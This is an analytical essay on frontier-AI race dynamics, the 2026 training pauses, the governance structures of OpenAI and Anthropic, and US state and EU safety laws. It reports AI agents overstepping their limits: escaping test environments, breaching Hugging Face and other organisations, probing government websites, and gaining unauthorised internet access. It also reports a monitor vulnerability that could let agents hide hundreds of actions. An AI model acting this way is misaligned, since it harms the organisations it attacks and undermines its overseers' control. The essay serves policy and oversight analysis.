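The problem Anthropic describes resembles the prisoner's dilemma, a game theory example in which two parties each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to the developers that summer.

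Suppose developers A and B each decide whether to race or pause. The numbers below are invented, and a higher number is better for that developer.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A races | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B pauses, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by pausing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by pausing. A gets 1 more by racing in either case, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had paused.

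Because a developer gains 1 by racing, pausing becomes the better choice once the expected penalty for racing, which is the probability of detection multiplied by the fine, exceeds 1. If a regulator catches one racer in five, the fine must exceed 5. If it catches four in five, a fine of more than 1.25 is enough. A promise without a penalty does not change these payoffs, even if the people who made it were sincere.

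Repeated choices can also help. If A and B choose again every month, and each will race forever once the other has raced, a developer that breaks the truce gains 1 in the first month and loses 2 every month after. Pausing is then the better choice for any developer that values each month's result at more than a third of the previous month's. But this works only if each developer can quickly see what the other is doing.

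The model leaves out a lot. There are more than two frontier developers, and a truce between some of them may only help the rest. Real pauses can be short or partial. The numbers exclude effects on everyone else, so racing may be far worse for the public than the table shows. A developer that wins the race might also become too rich or too important to punish.

Karnofsky rejects the comparison for today's industry because he thinks some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. For example, a company in second place might get a payoff of 2 if everyone races, because it may catch up, but only 1 if everyone pauses, because it stays second. That company would refuse a joint pause even if someone could enforce it. A fine could still make it stop, but an appeal to shared interests would not.

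The table also leaves out the risk that racing poses to the developer itself. If racing gives a developer a one in five chance of losing more than 5 in an accident, the developer should pause even without a regulator, whatever its rival does. Something like this seems to have happened in the summer of 2026.

### The pauses of July to September

In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Axios reported that Sam Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause training. On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for the latest models it was preparing for release. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August.

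Some of the 2026 pauses resembled the conditional promises in safety frameworks. Reuters reported on 7 August that OpenAI could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached a "critical" level of capability, and had paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls.

Anthropic's models breached three organisations during tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a post of 31 August, Anthropic said it had halted its external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments.

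The broadest pause came in September, after an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training, evaluation and most tool use for its most capable models. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to 2 September, while the Press Trust of India dates it to 20 September. The later date fits better with The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, which quotes OpenAI as saying it resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites.

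OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

| | Trigger | What stopped | How long | Who could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July and August | The Hugging Face breach | Some reinforcement learning, and the largest planned run | Two weeks; the large run restarted on 28 August | OpenAI; outside investigators examined the breach |
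| Anthropic, summer | Follows breaches during its own tests | Riskier training environments and external cyber evaluations | Several weeks for the training environments | Anthropic |
| OpenAI, September | A model's access to the internet | Training, evaluation and most tool use for the most capable models | 11 days; ended on 1 October | OpenAI; outside evaluators had not verified its repairs |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Failures in internal tests | The public release | Still shelved at the last report | Anyone can see whether it is on sale, but not whether OpenAI uses it internally |

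The companies made all these decisions themselves, and neither waited for the other to stop. This counts against the simplest reading of the game, in which nobody ever pauses alone. It counts less against Anthropic's February argument, because the pauses lasted weeks rather than years and the companies were mostly repairing their own security. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after it restarted its largest training run, so the August pause can't have delayed the company much.

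Karnofsky predicted in February that no frontier developer would slow down significantly because of a policy like Anthropic's. That prediction has held up fairly well. Most of the pauses followed a breach, whereas the original policy was meant to stop a developer before its models could do serious harm.

OpenAI used the September pause to have teams of AI agents attack its own defences. According to The Tribune, the agents found previously unknown software flaws, escaped their restricted environments and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and barred internet access during frontier training. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors.

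Outsiders have some reason to be cautious about those monitors. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published a pilot review they had carried out earlier in the year. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the two organisations found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had since patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the patches.

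### Calls to slow down together

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, employees of the leading developers published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down* reports that the first signatories worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta and included chief executives and chief scientists. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, found 1,324 names on the letter a few days later.

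The letter's signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", meaning the use of AI to build better AI. They do not ask anyone to slow down yet. As Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, they want the tools in case a slowdown becomes necessary. One such tool might be a reliable way to check that a rival has stopped a large training run, which would raise the probability of detection in the two-developer game.

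OpenAI endorsed the letter as a company. In a statement quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, it said that progress might one day be so fast that the world would need to pace it. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argues for preparing early, because developers and governments that wait until they need to coordinate may be unable to, or may have to use much worse methods. His argument is persuasive, but a request for tools hardly constrains a developer, since an executive could sign the letter and start a larger training run the next day without breaking any promise.

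Amodei went further on 12 September in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed that developers let independent evaluators work inside their companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. According to the news agency ANI, Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators, while Elon Musk posted "Dario is right". But Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns.

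The essay partly answers a criticism that Williams and Freund made in March. They argued that if Anthropic believed no company could safely stop alone, it should be pushing much harder for rules that apply to everyone. Amodei's second and third steps are attempts to do that, but neither commits Anthropic to stop if the others refuse.

During the summer's pauses, the public mostly had to take the companies' word for what had stopped and what they had fixed. Embedded evaluators would address this weakness. The pilot review at OpenAI gives some idea of what outsiders can find when a company gives them access. It is not clear that either company has yet given evaluators the standing access that Amodei described. The external auditors under the White House accord may have a more limited role, because they judge a company's controls only by the company's own intentions.

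Violations must also have consequences once they are detected. An evaluator who sees a company break its own safety rules can tell its managers and perhaps the public, but cannot stop the training or fine the company. Bad publicity may be enough to deter a company that depends on nervous customers or has just sold shares, but probably not one that believes its next model will put it permanently ahead.

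Companies would find it even harder to coordinate a slowdown, because an agreement to do so could breach antitrust law. A government order would avoid most of that risk, which may be one reason the employees addressed their letter to Washington.

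## Boards, charters and trusts at OpenAI and Anthropic

When an evaluator or auditor reports a danger, somebody inside the company needs the authority to act on it, even if the executives object. OpenAI and Anthropic both adopted unusual legal structures that were meant to give this authority to people who do not profit from the company. A fair test of these structures is whether they have ever stopped something the executives wanted to do.

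### Five days at OpenAI in November 2023

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to attract investors, capped their returns, and left the nonprofit's board in control of both. The directors' duty was to OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that outperforms people at most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity. The subsidiary's operating agreement advised investors to think of their money as something like a donation. The board could dismiss the chief executive at any time without asking the investors or the staff.

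On Friday 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman. The four were Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and three outside directors, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. They gave little public explanation beyond saying that Altman had not been consistently candid with them. Greg Brockman, whom they had removed as chairman, resigned the same day.

The directors had the legal power to do this, but they did not control the money, computers and staff that the company depended on. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and supplied its computers, yet it had no seat on the board and learned of the decision just before the public did. By Monday it had offered Altman and Brockman a new AI research group to lead. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board reinstated Altman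 and resigned. The signers included Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal three days earlier.

Investors also wanted Altman back. Some had been about to buy shares from employees at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale in doubt. Many employees therefore had a financial reason to sign the letter, besides their loyalty to Altman.

Late on 21 November OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, while D'Angelo stayed and two new directors joined him. If the directors had held out, their charity might have been left with very advanced models and almost no staff who could run them.

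The directors weakened their position by dismissing a popular chief executive without detailing their accusation against him. They might have kept more support among employees if they had published their evidence. Toner later said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information, including about safety processes. A law firm that reviewed the events for the new board concluded in March 2024 that the old directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. According to OpenAI's summary of the review, the directors had not dismissed him over product safety concerns.

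The crisis shows that directors can't enforce a decision that the staff and the main supplier both reject. It leaves open whether a board could stop the release of a dangerous model, because no release was at issue. Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* traces OpenAI's later restructuring effort to this episode.

### What the attorneys general obtained

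OpenAI's first restructuring plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Kathy Jennings, the attorney general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, began a review in October 2024 and worked with her California counterpart, Rob Bonta. They had a say because OpenAI was a charity. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, and *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity".

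In 2025, after pressure from both officials, OpenAI announced a new plan that kept the nonprofit in control. This is the clearest known case of anyone stopping a major decision that OpenAI's leaders wanted. Both officials were elected and had powers under charity law, and OpenAI could not dismiss them or wait for them to resign.

OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025. The for-profit business became a public benefit corporation, and the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) put the foundation's stake at about 26 per cent, then worth $130 billion. Microsoft received about 27 per cent. The foundation holds only a minority stake, but it controls the company through a separate class of shares, Class N, which carries the sole right to appoint directors and the power to remove them.

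The two attorneys general agreed not to object in return for a list of commitments. The most important ones concern who decides about safety.

| Commitment | Basis | Who can act on a breach |
|---|---|---|
| The foundation appoints and can remove the company's directors | The company's charter and the agreements with both states | The foundation's board; the attorneys general |
| On safety and security, directors may consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests | The company's charter and the agreements with both states | The foundation, as a stockholder; the attorneys general |
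| The foundation's safety committee can halt the release of a model | A 2024 board resolution, a contract between the foundation and the company, and the agreements with both states | The foundation; the attorneys general |
| Within a year, a second foundation director serves only on the foundation's board | The agreements with both states | The attorneys general |
| The company publishes a report at least once a year on its progress towards the mission | The agreements with both states | The attorneys general |

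The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) gives the state a fairly strong position. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and OpenAI cannot end the agreement without the attorney general's written consent. Senior managers must be available to meet his office every quarter. OpenAI must also give him 21 days' notice before the foundation consents to a change of control, a change of mission or a reduction in the foundation's rights. He can hire experts to examine the plan at the foundation's expense.

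However, the right to notice does not include a veto, so the attorney general would have to use the 21 days to persuade OpenAI or find grounds to go to court. The agreement sets no fixed penalties and gives users and other members of the public no right to enforce it. Most of the commitments about control last only as long as the foundation holds its Class N shares, which its board may decide to give up.

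Critics of the deal disagreed about how much it achieved. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), from a group of lawyers and AI policy advocates who had opposed the first plan, called the outcome a substantial improvement on that plan but still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The nonprofit directors' only attempt to replace the chief executive also failed.

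OpenAI now depends less on any one supplier than before. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to provide OpenAI's cloud computing, although OpenAI also agreed to buy another $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft.

### A committee that can halt a release

The foundation exercises its authority over safety through its Safety and Security Committee. The committee's chair is Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. He sits on the foundation's board and may attend the company's board meetings only as an observer. The committee can require changes to a model or stop its release even if OpenAI's risk thresholds would allow the release.

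Kolter described the committee's use of this power when he testified in May 2026 in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, an early funder of OpenAI who accuses it of abandoning its charitable purpose. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), he said the committee had formally requested a delay twice and had caused other delays by asking for more information before its final review. He also said OpenAI had never pushed back.

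This is the best evidence that any internal body at either company has slowed a release. It comes from the committee's own chair, but he gave it in court. He did not make clear which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. The lack of pushback could mean that OpenAI's executives respect the committee, or that it has asked only for delays that mattered little to them. A delay that let a rival release its model first would be a harder test.

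The committee's power to halt a release would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, because OpenAI's agents carried it out during internal tests. The committee may also review how OpenAI develops its models, so it could have asked for safer testing. OpenAI's staff had noticed suspicious activity by the agents weeks earlier, but nobody outside the company knows whether the staff told the committee. OpenAI said afterwards that the committee would oversee its investigation.

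Several features of the foundation make close supervision unlikely. The committee's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that they have their own staff. By September 2026, Kolter was the only member of the foundation's board who did not also sit on the company's board. OpenAI had until late October to have a second such director, but in July it had added two new directors to both boards. Both new directors run companies that are significant OpenAI customers.

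If the foundation wanted to replace the company's directors for neglecting safety, most of the foundation's directors would have to vote themselves off the company's board. Those who serve on both boards must take yearly training on their separate duties, but the company's chief compliance officer helps provide it. In the same trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and said the public benefit corporation was the part of OpenAI that ensures safety. He was answering a question about safety research, which the foundation does not do. The description is still strange, because a foundation committee can overrule the company on safety.

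The foundation also has a financial interest in the company's success. Not For Private Gain put the value of its stake at close to $200 billion by September 2026. If halting a model lowered OpenAI's value by a tenth, the foundation would lose almost $20 billion that it could have spent on curing diseases or protecting people from AI. Its directors must consider only the mission in safety decisions, but they could sincerely believe that the money serves the mission.

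Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the rule that directors must ignore stockholders' interests on safety issues, mainly because of its security failures. Those failures are weak evidence of a breach, since a company can fail at security even if no director put profit first. An attorney general would need the board's minutes or a witness to prove a breach.

### The duty to balance

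OpenAI's rule on safety goes further than the law on public benefit corporations. Delaware requires the directors of such a company to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before selling shares to the public, defines the company's public benefit as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term good.

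The statute gives none of the three a fixed weight. Suppose a board can release a model now, or spend six months repairing a flaw and lose $5 billion in sales. Either choice satisfies the duty to balance if the directors are well informed and have no conflict of interest, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. An investor who sued over the lost sales or over the release of the flawed model would probably lose.

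Judges rarely overrule such decisions, partly because American courts generally trust directors to know their business better than judges. Here the legislature also wrote that deference into the statute. The deference protects a cautious board as much as a reckless one. When Anthropic gave up Pentagon business to keep its two limits, its directors did not have to claim that the refusal would eventually benefit stockholders. Directors of an ordinary company also have wide discretion, but they are expected to connect their decisions to stockholders' interests.

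Only stockholders may sue to enforce the balancing requirement, and they must together hold at least 2 per cent of the company's shares. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, the threshold is 2 per cent or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. Under the statute, directors owe no duty to the people their company affects, so someone harmed by a model would need another legal basis for a claim.

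Listing therefore greatly reduces the shareholding needed to bring a case. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reported that investors were expecting Anthropic to be valued at $1.5 trillion. At that valuation, 2 per cent of the shares would cost $30 billion, but after a listing, one share in every 750,000, worth $2 million, would be enough. Some of Anthropic's employees could probably then bring a case, though they would have to show that no sensible person would have made the board's decision.

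A public benefit corporation must also report to its stockholders at least every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit. Delaware law does not require the company to publish the report or have an outsider check it. OpenAI made a stricter promise to the attorneys general, to publish a report every year, but it had not published the first one by September 2026.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

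Anthropic, which has no parent charity, created a Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. The Trust owns Class T shares, which carry the right to elect some of the company's directors. Anthropic describes the Trust as an independent body of five people who have experience in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, and who have no financial interest in the company.

The trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Two founding trustees, Kanika Bahl and Zach Robinson, have left. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge on California's Supreme Court, has joined, as has Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, who was added later. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Trustees who are eminent generalists may be better at resisting a chief executive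 than at recognising a dangerous model.

The Trust's main power is to choose a majority of the board. It has no authority over daily management or strategy, and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that it cannot dismiss Dario Amodei directly. To remove him, the trustees would have to elect directors willing to vote him out, which would be a slow way to stop an imminent model release.

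A single vacancy can also remove the Trust's majority. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the board had seven seats in early October 2026. Common stockholders had elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, preferred stockholders had elected one director, and the Trust filled the other four seats. One of the Trust's seats had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by stockholders, with Dario Amodei, the chief executive, breaking ties. During those months, the Trust's directors could not have outvoted the three stockholder-elected directors if those three had voted together.

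Stockholders can change the Trust without the trustees' consent. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes three ways to amend it.

- The trustees and the stockholders can agree on a change.
- The trustees and the directors could agree on one, but only until the trustees gained the power to elect most of the board.
- A large enough majority of stockholders can make a change alone. The required majority grows over time.

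The third route is useful because the trustees choose one another, so without it nobody could correct a Trust that had become incompetent or eccentric. But it also means that the Trust can restrain the stockholders only until enough of them want to remove it. Outsiders could not tell exactly what that threshold was, because Anthropic had still not published the trust agreement in early October 2026.

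There is no public record of the Trust stopping anything that Anthropic's executives wanted. The most obvious occasion to do so was in February 2026, when Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause training if safeguards fell behind. Under the company's policy, the board was to approve changes to its safety framework in consultation with the Trust. No trustee objected publicly. The trustees may have agreed with Anthropic's reasons, or may have won changes to earlier drafts. Outsiders can't see advice given in private, so the Trust may have had more influence than is publicly known.

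### What the stock market listing changed

Anthropic's listing in November brought in public investors, but the company had already arranged for them to have little say. Its registration statement describes a single Class F share, which belongs to a company formed by Anthropic's seven co-founders and carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on most stockholder matters. The founders therefore control the election of the directors whom the Trust does not choose. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* says each founder gets one vote on how to use the share. If most of them cannot agree, its votes generally follow those of the ordinary stockholders (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*).

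This protects the company's mission from investors who want quick returns. A fund that bought every ordinary share on the market could not replace the board. But the founders include the chief executive, the president and other senior managers, and the Trust exists partly to check them.

Employees who are not founders get Class E shares, which carry votes on certain limited matters. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. If he is right, Anthropic's charter gives voting power to something like the alliance that defeated OpenAI's board. Anthropic's employees could then vote instead of threatening to resign, as OpenAI's had to do to get their chief executive back. The trustees would still be in a strong position if a dispute divided the founders or the staff.

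The founders' control of Anthropic is not permanent. International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports that a 450-day transition begins if fewer than three founders remain at the company for 90 consecutive days. The founders' and employees' special shares then disappear. The Standard reports that the board will afterwards divide into three groups whose terms end in different years, so that a hostile buyer could not replace all the directors at once. The Trust would then be the most powerful remaining voter.

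Because the Trust elects most of the directors, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from some of its rules on board independence. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and Dario's sister, on the board's nominating and governance committee. The board also has a safety and risk committee, which might serve as the independent committee that the White House accord requires. When Anthropic filed, the safety and risk committee's members were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

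Listing gives outsiders one stronger tool, because people who buy shares in a public offering can sue the company over a materially false statement in its registration statement without proving that it meant to deceive them. Anthropic warned investors that its public purpose might lead it to delay or abandon profitable opportunities, which makes it harder for them to complain when it puts safety first.

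OpenAI reportedly also plans to go public, in 2027 or sooner. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the foundation's appointment rights and the safety committee's contract would remain in force after the listing.

### Employees as a check on executives

Within days of Altman's dismissal, OpenAI's employees had pressured the board into reinstating him, which its investors had no legal power to do. Few workers have as much power over an employer as AI researchers do, because their skills are scarce and rivals are eager to hire them. Google's employees used the same advantage in 2018, when they objected to Project Maven.

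But the OpenAI letter restored a chief executive to power and did nothing to restrain him. Employees would find it much harder to unite over a safety problem, which may be secret, technical or open to dispute. Those who own shares also stand to lose money if the company delays a product. If only a few dozen researchers are worried, they cannot threaten a mass resignation.

Employees who leave can speak publicly unless they have promised not to. In May 2024 journalists revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to agree never to criticise it, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned, which for some were most of their wealth. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused to sign. Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to employees' shares. OpenAI said it had never taken back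 such shares, and it released former employees from the promise.

The reversal is a rare case of former employees changing a leading AI developer's policy, but it took press coverage. Anthropic had also put non-disparagement terms into some severance agreements. In 2024 it began removing them and said it would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

Resignations have had less effect. Sutskever and Jan Leike, who together led OpenAI's research on controlling future AI systems, left in May 2024. Leike wrote that safety had come second to products, and OpenAI dissolved their team. In July 2026 OpenAI's head of safety systems announced his departure days before the attack on Hugging Face, though he may have had unrelated reasons for leaving. An employee who resigns in protest warns the public but leaves decisions to colleagues who were willing to stay. Anthropic's founders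 left OpenAI in 2020 and 2021, partly over its direction, but OpenAI did not change course, and their new company became its competitor.

Whistleblowing lets employees object without resigning. In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of AI developers, most of them from OpenAI, asked the companies to set up anonymous ways of reporting risks to their boards, regulators and independent experts. They also asked the companies to promise not to retaliate against people who went public when those channels failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, but that much of what worried them was legal. Some American states have since passed whistleblower laws that cover AI developers' staff.

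A report also has to reach someone who can investigate it. At OpenAI that would ideally be Kolter's committee, but its members are part-time directors who might have to ask the company's own managers whether a warning about a flawed test was true.

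## Legal duties on AI developers, tested on the 2026 agent breaches

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, bars frontier developers from punishing a safety researcher who reports a concern to the state attorney general. The researcher must have reasonable cause to believe that the company is creating a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe or has violated SB 53. The law took effect on 1 January 2026 and was the first American statute on the safety of frontier models. Goodwin (2025) notes that the governor had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024.

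New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, and the European Union's AI Act has regulated general-purpose models since August 2025. All four impose statutory duties that a company cannot escape by revising a policy on its website. But only the Californian and European rules were in force when developers disclosed in the summer of 2026 that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems.

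### What the four laws require

The three American laws use the same basic template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). They address catastrophic risk, which they define as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evaded the control of its developer or user.

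New York's requirements come from *S. 8828*, which rewrote the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Illinois's requirements come from its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | EU AI Act, general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered? | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Same thresholds as California | Providers of models on the EU market; the strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
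| Safety framework | Publish one and comply with it | Publish a detailed one and comply with it | Publish one and comply with it | Assess and reduce systemic risks; a voluntary code adds a written framework |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after reasonable belief | 72 hours after reasonable belief | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year | No yearly audit, but the Commission can evaluate models |
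| Whistleblower protection | For staff who handle safety risks | None in the act itself | For staff who handle safety risks | Under the EU's general whistleblower law |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per further violation | $1 million, then $3 million per further violation | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Enforcer | State attorney general | State attorney general, with a new office in the Department of Financial Services | State attorney general | European Commission, through its AI Office |
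| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 2028 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |

All three states also require a report within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The EU's deadlines in days come from its code of practice, which companies may sign to help show they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused.

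The event that triggers the duty to report matters more than whether the deadline is 15 days or 72 hours. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, had proposed California's 15 days and wanted to require a report only once an incident had definitely happened. Legislators won the shorter deadline and the standard of reasonable belief, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). A developer in New York will therefore have to report a likely incident even if its engineers are still working out what happened.

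An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required yearly audits from 2030, to allow time for the number of auditors to grow, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The final version dropped the audits. Of the three states, only Illinois requires an audit, and its rules are much firmer than those in the White House accord. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make the auditor's payment depend on the result. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

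### How a framework becomes an enforceable promise

Until 2026, a safety framework was a voluntary commitment, and a developer that ignored it risked only some bad publicity. Under SB 53, a large developer must write a framework, publish it and comply with it, and the attorney general can seek a penalty if it does not. The New York and Illinois laws use nearly the same words. Each law separately forbids a developer from making false or misleading statements about its compliance, unless it made them reasonably and in good faith.

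An attorney general enforcing SB 53 only has to show that the company wrote one thing and did another, whereas a regulator using deception law has to prove something about consumers.

But each company still writes its own framework, as under the Seoul commitments. SB 53 lists ten subjects that a framework must cover, including how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and how it manages risks from models it uses internally. The law does not set the thresholds or specify which safeguards are enough. A company may also weaken its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. If Anthropic's old promise to pause training had been in a framework under SB 53, the company could still have withdrawn it in February 2026.

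Vague wording also makes a framework harder to enforce. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, claimed that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI disputed the claim, and that the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The watchdog thought the framework required the safeguards for any model with high cyber capability, whereas OpenAI said it required them only if the model could also work independently for long periods. A judge would have to interpret a framework that OpenAI had written and could clarify in its own favour before the next release.

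As with deception law, a company can limit its legal risk by promising less, so a careful developer with a demanding framework takes on more risk than a careless rival with a weak one. The EU's AI Act partly avoids this problem because it requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks whatever their frameworks say, although regulators and courts then have to decide how much mitigation is enough.

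### Penalties and company size

Reuters reported in August, citing one source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. The figure is unaudited and projects recent revenue over a full year, but it is still useful for comparing the penalties with the size of a leading developer.

| Cap | For a company with $65 billion in yearly revenue | For a company with $500 million |
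|---|---|---|
| $1 million (California; first violation in New York and Illinois) | 0.0015% of revenue, or about 8 minutes of sales | 0.2%, or about 17.5 hours |
| $3 million (later violations in New York and Illinois) | About 0.005%, or 24 minutes | 0.6%, or a little over 2 days |
| 3% of turnover (EU) | $1.95 billion, or 11 days | $15 million, though the €15 million minimum cap may be higher |

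For the larger company, the maximum European fine is 1,950 times the maximum Californian fine. However, the European cap depends on audited turnover in the previous financial year, which for a fast-growing company could be far below its current run rate.

Suppose a developer of this size has a new model that would add a tenth to its revenue, or almost $18 million a day, but the developer's framework requires another week of testing. Executives who cared only about money would release the model early, because waiting would delay about $125 million in sales, while releasing it would risk a penalty of at most $1 million for that violation.

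The American caps apply to each violation. If a large developer broke its framework 80 times, it could owe up to $80 million in California, or $238 million in New York, where every violation after the first can cost $3 million. Nobody yet knows how judges will count violations. If one badly secured test environment lets agents out on 80 occasions, a company will argue that its mistake counts as one violation.

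New York's legislators had wanted penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The New York Law Journal calls the final amounts "modest" and reports that the governor pressed for lower penalties. A lawsuit may hurt a developer more than the fine, since the state can demand internal documents and a court finding could alarm customers and investors. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents in all three states, but only large developers face civil penalties for failing to do so.

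### Which duties applied to the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, from 11 to 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without identifying the attacker. According to KQED, Hugging Face described more than 17,000 automated actions and could not yet tell whether the attack had affected customers' data. OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible and said so publicly the next day.

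SB 53 requires developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three involve actual death, injury or catastrophic harm, none of which the breach caused. The fourth occurs when a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, examined these conditions within weeks of the attack and concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report. The agents might have deceived OpenAI or simply used every means of completing their task. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking ability, not deception, so the exception for tests probably did not apply. Arnold and Llerena found the condition about catastrophic risk the hardest to meet, because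 the damage was limited and nobody was hurt.

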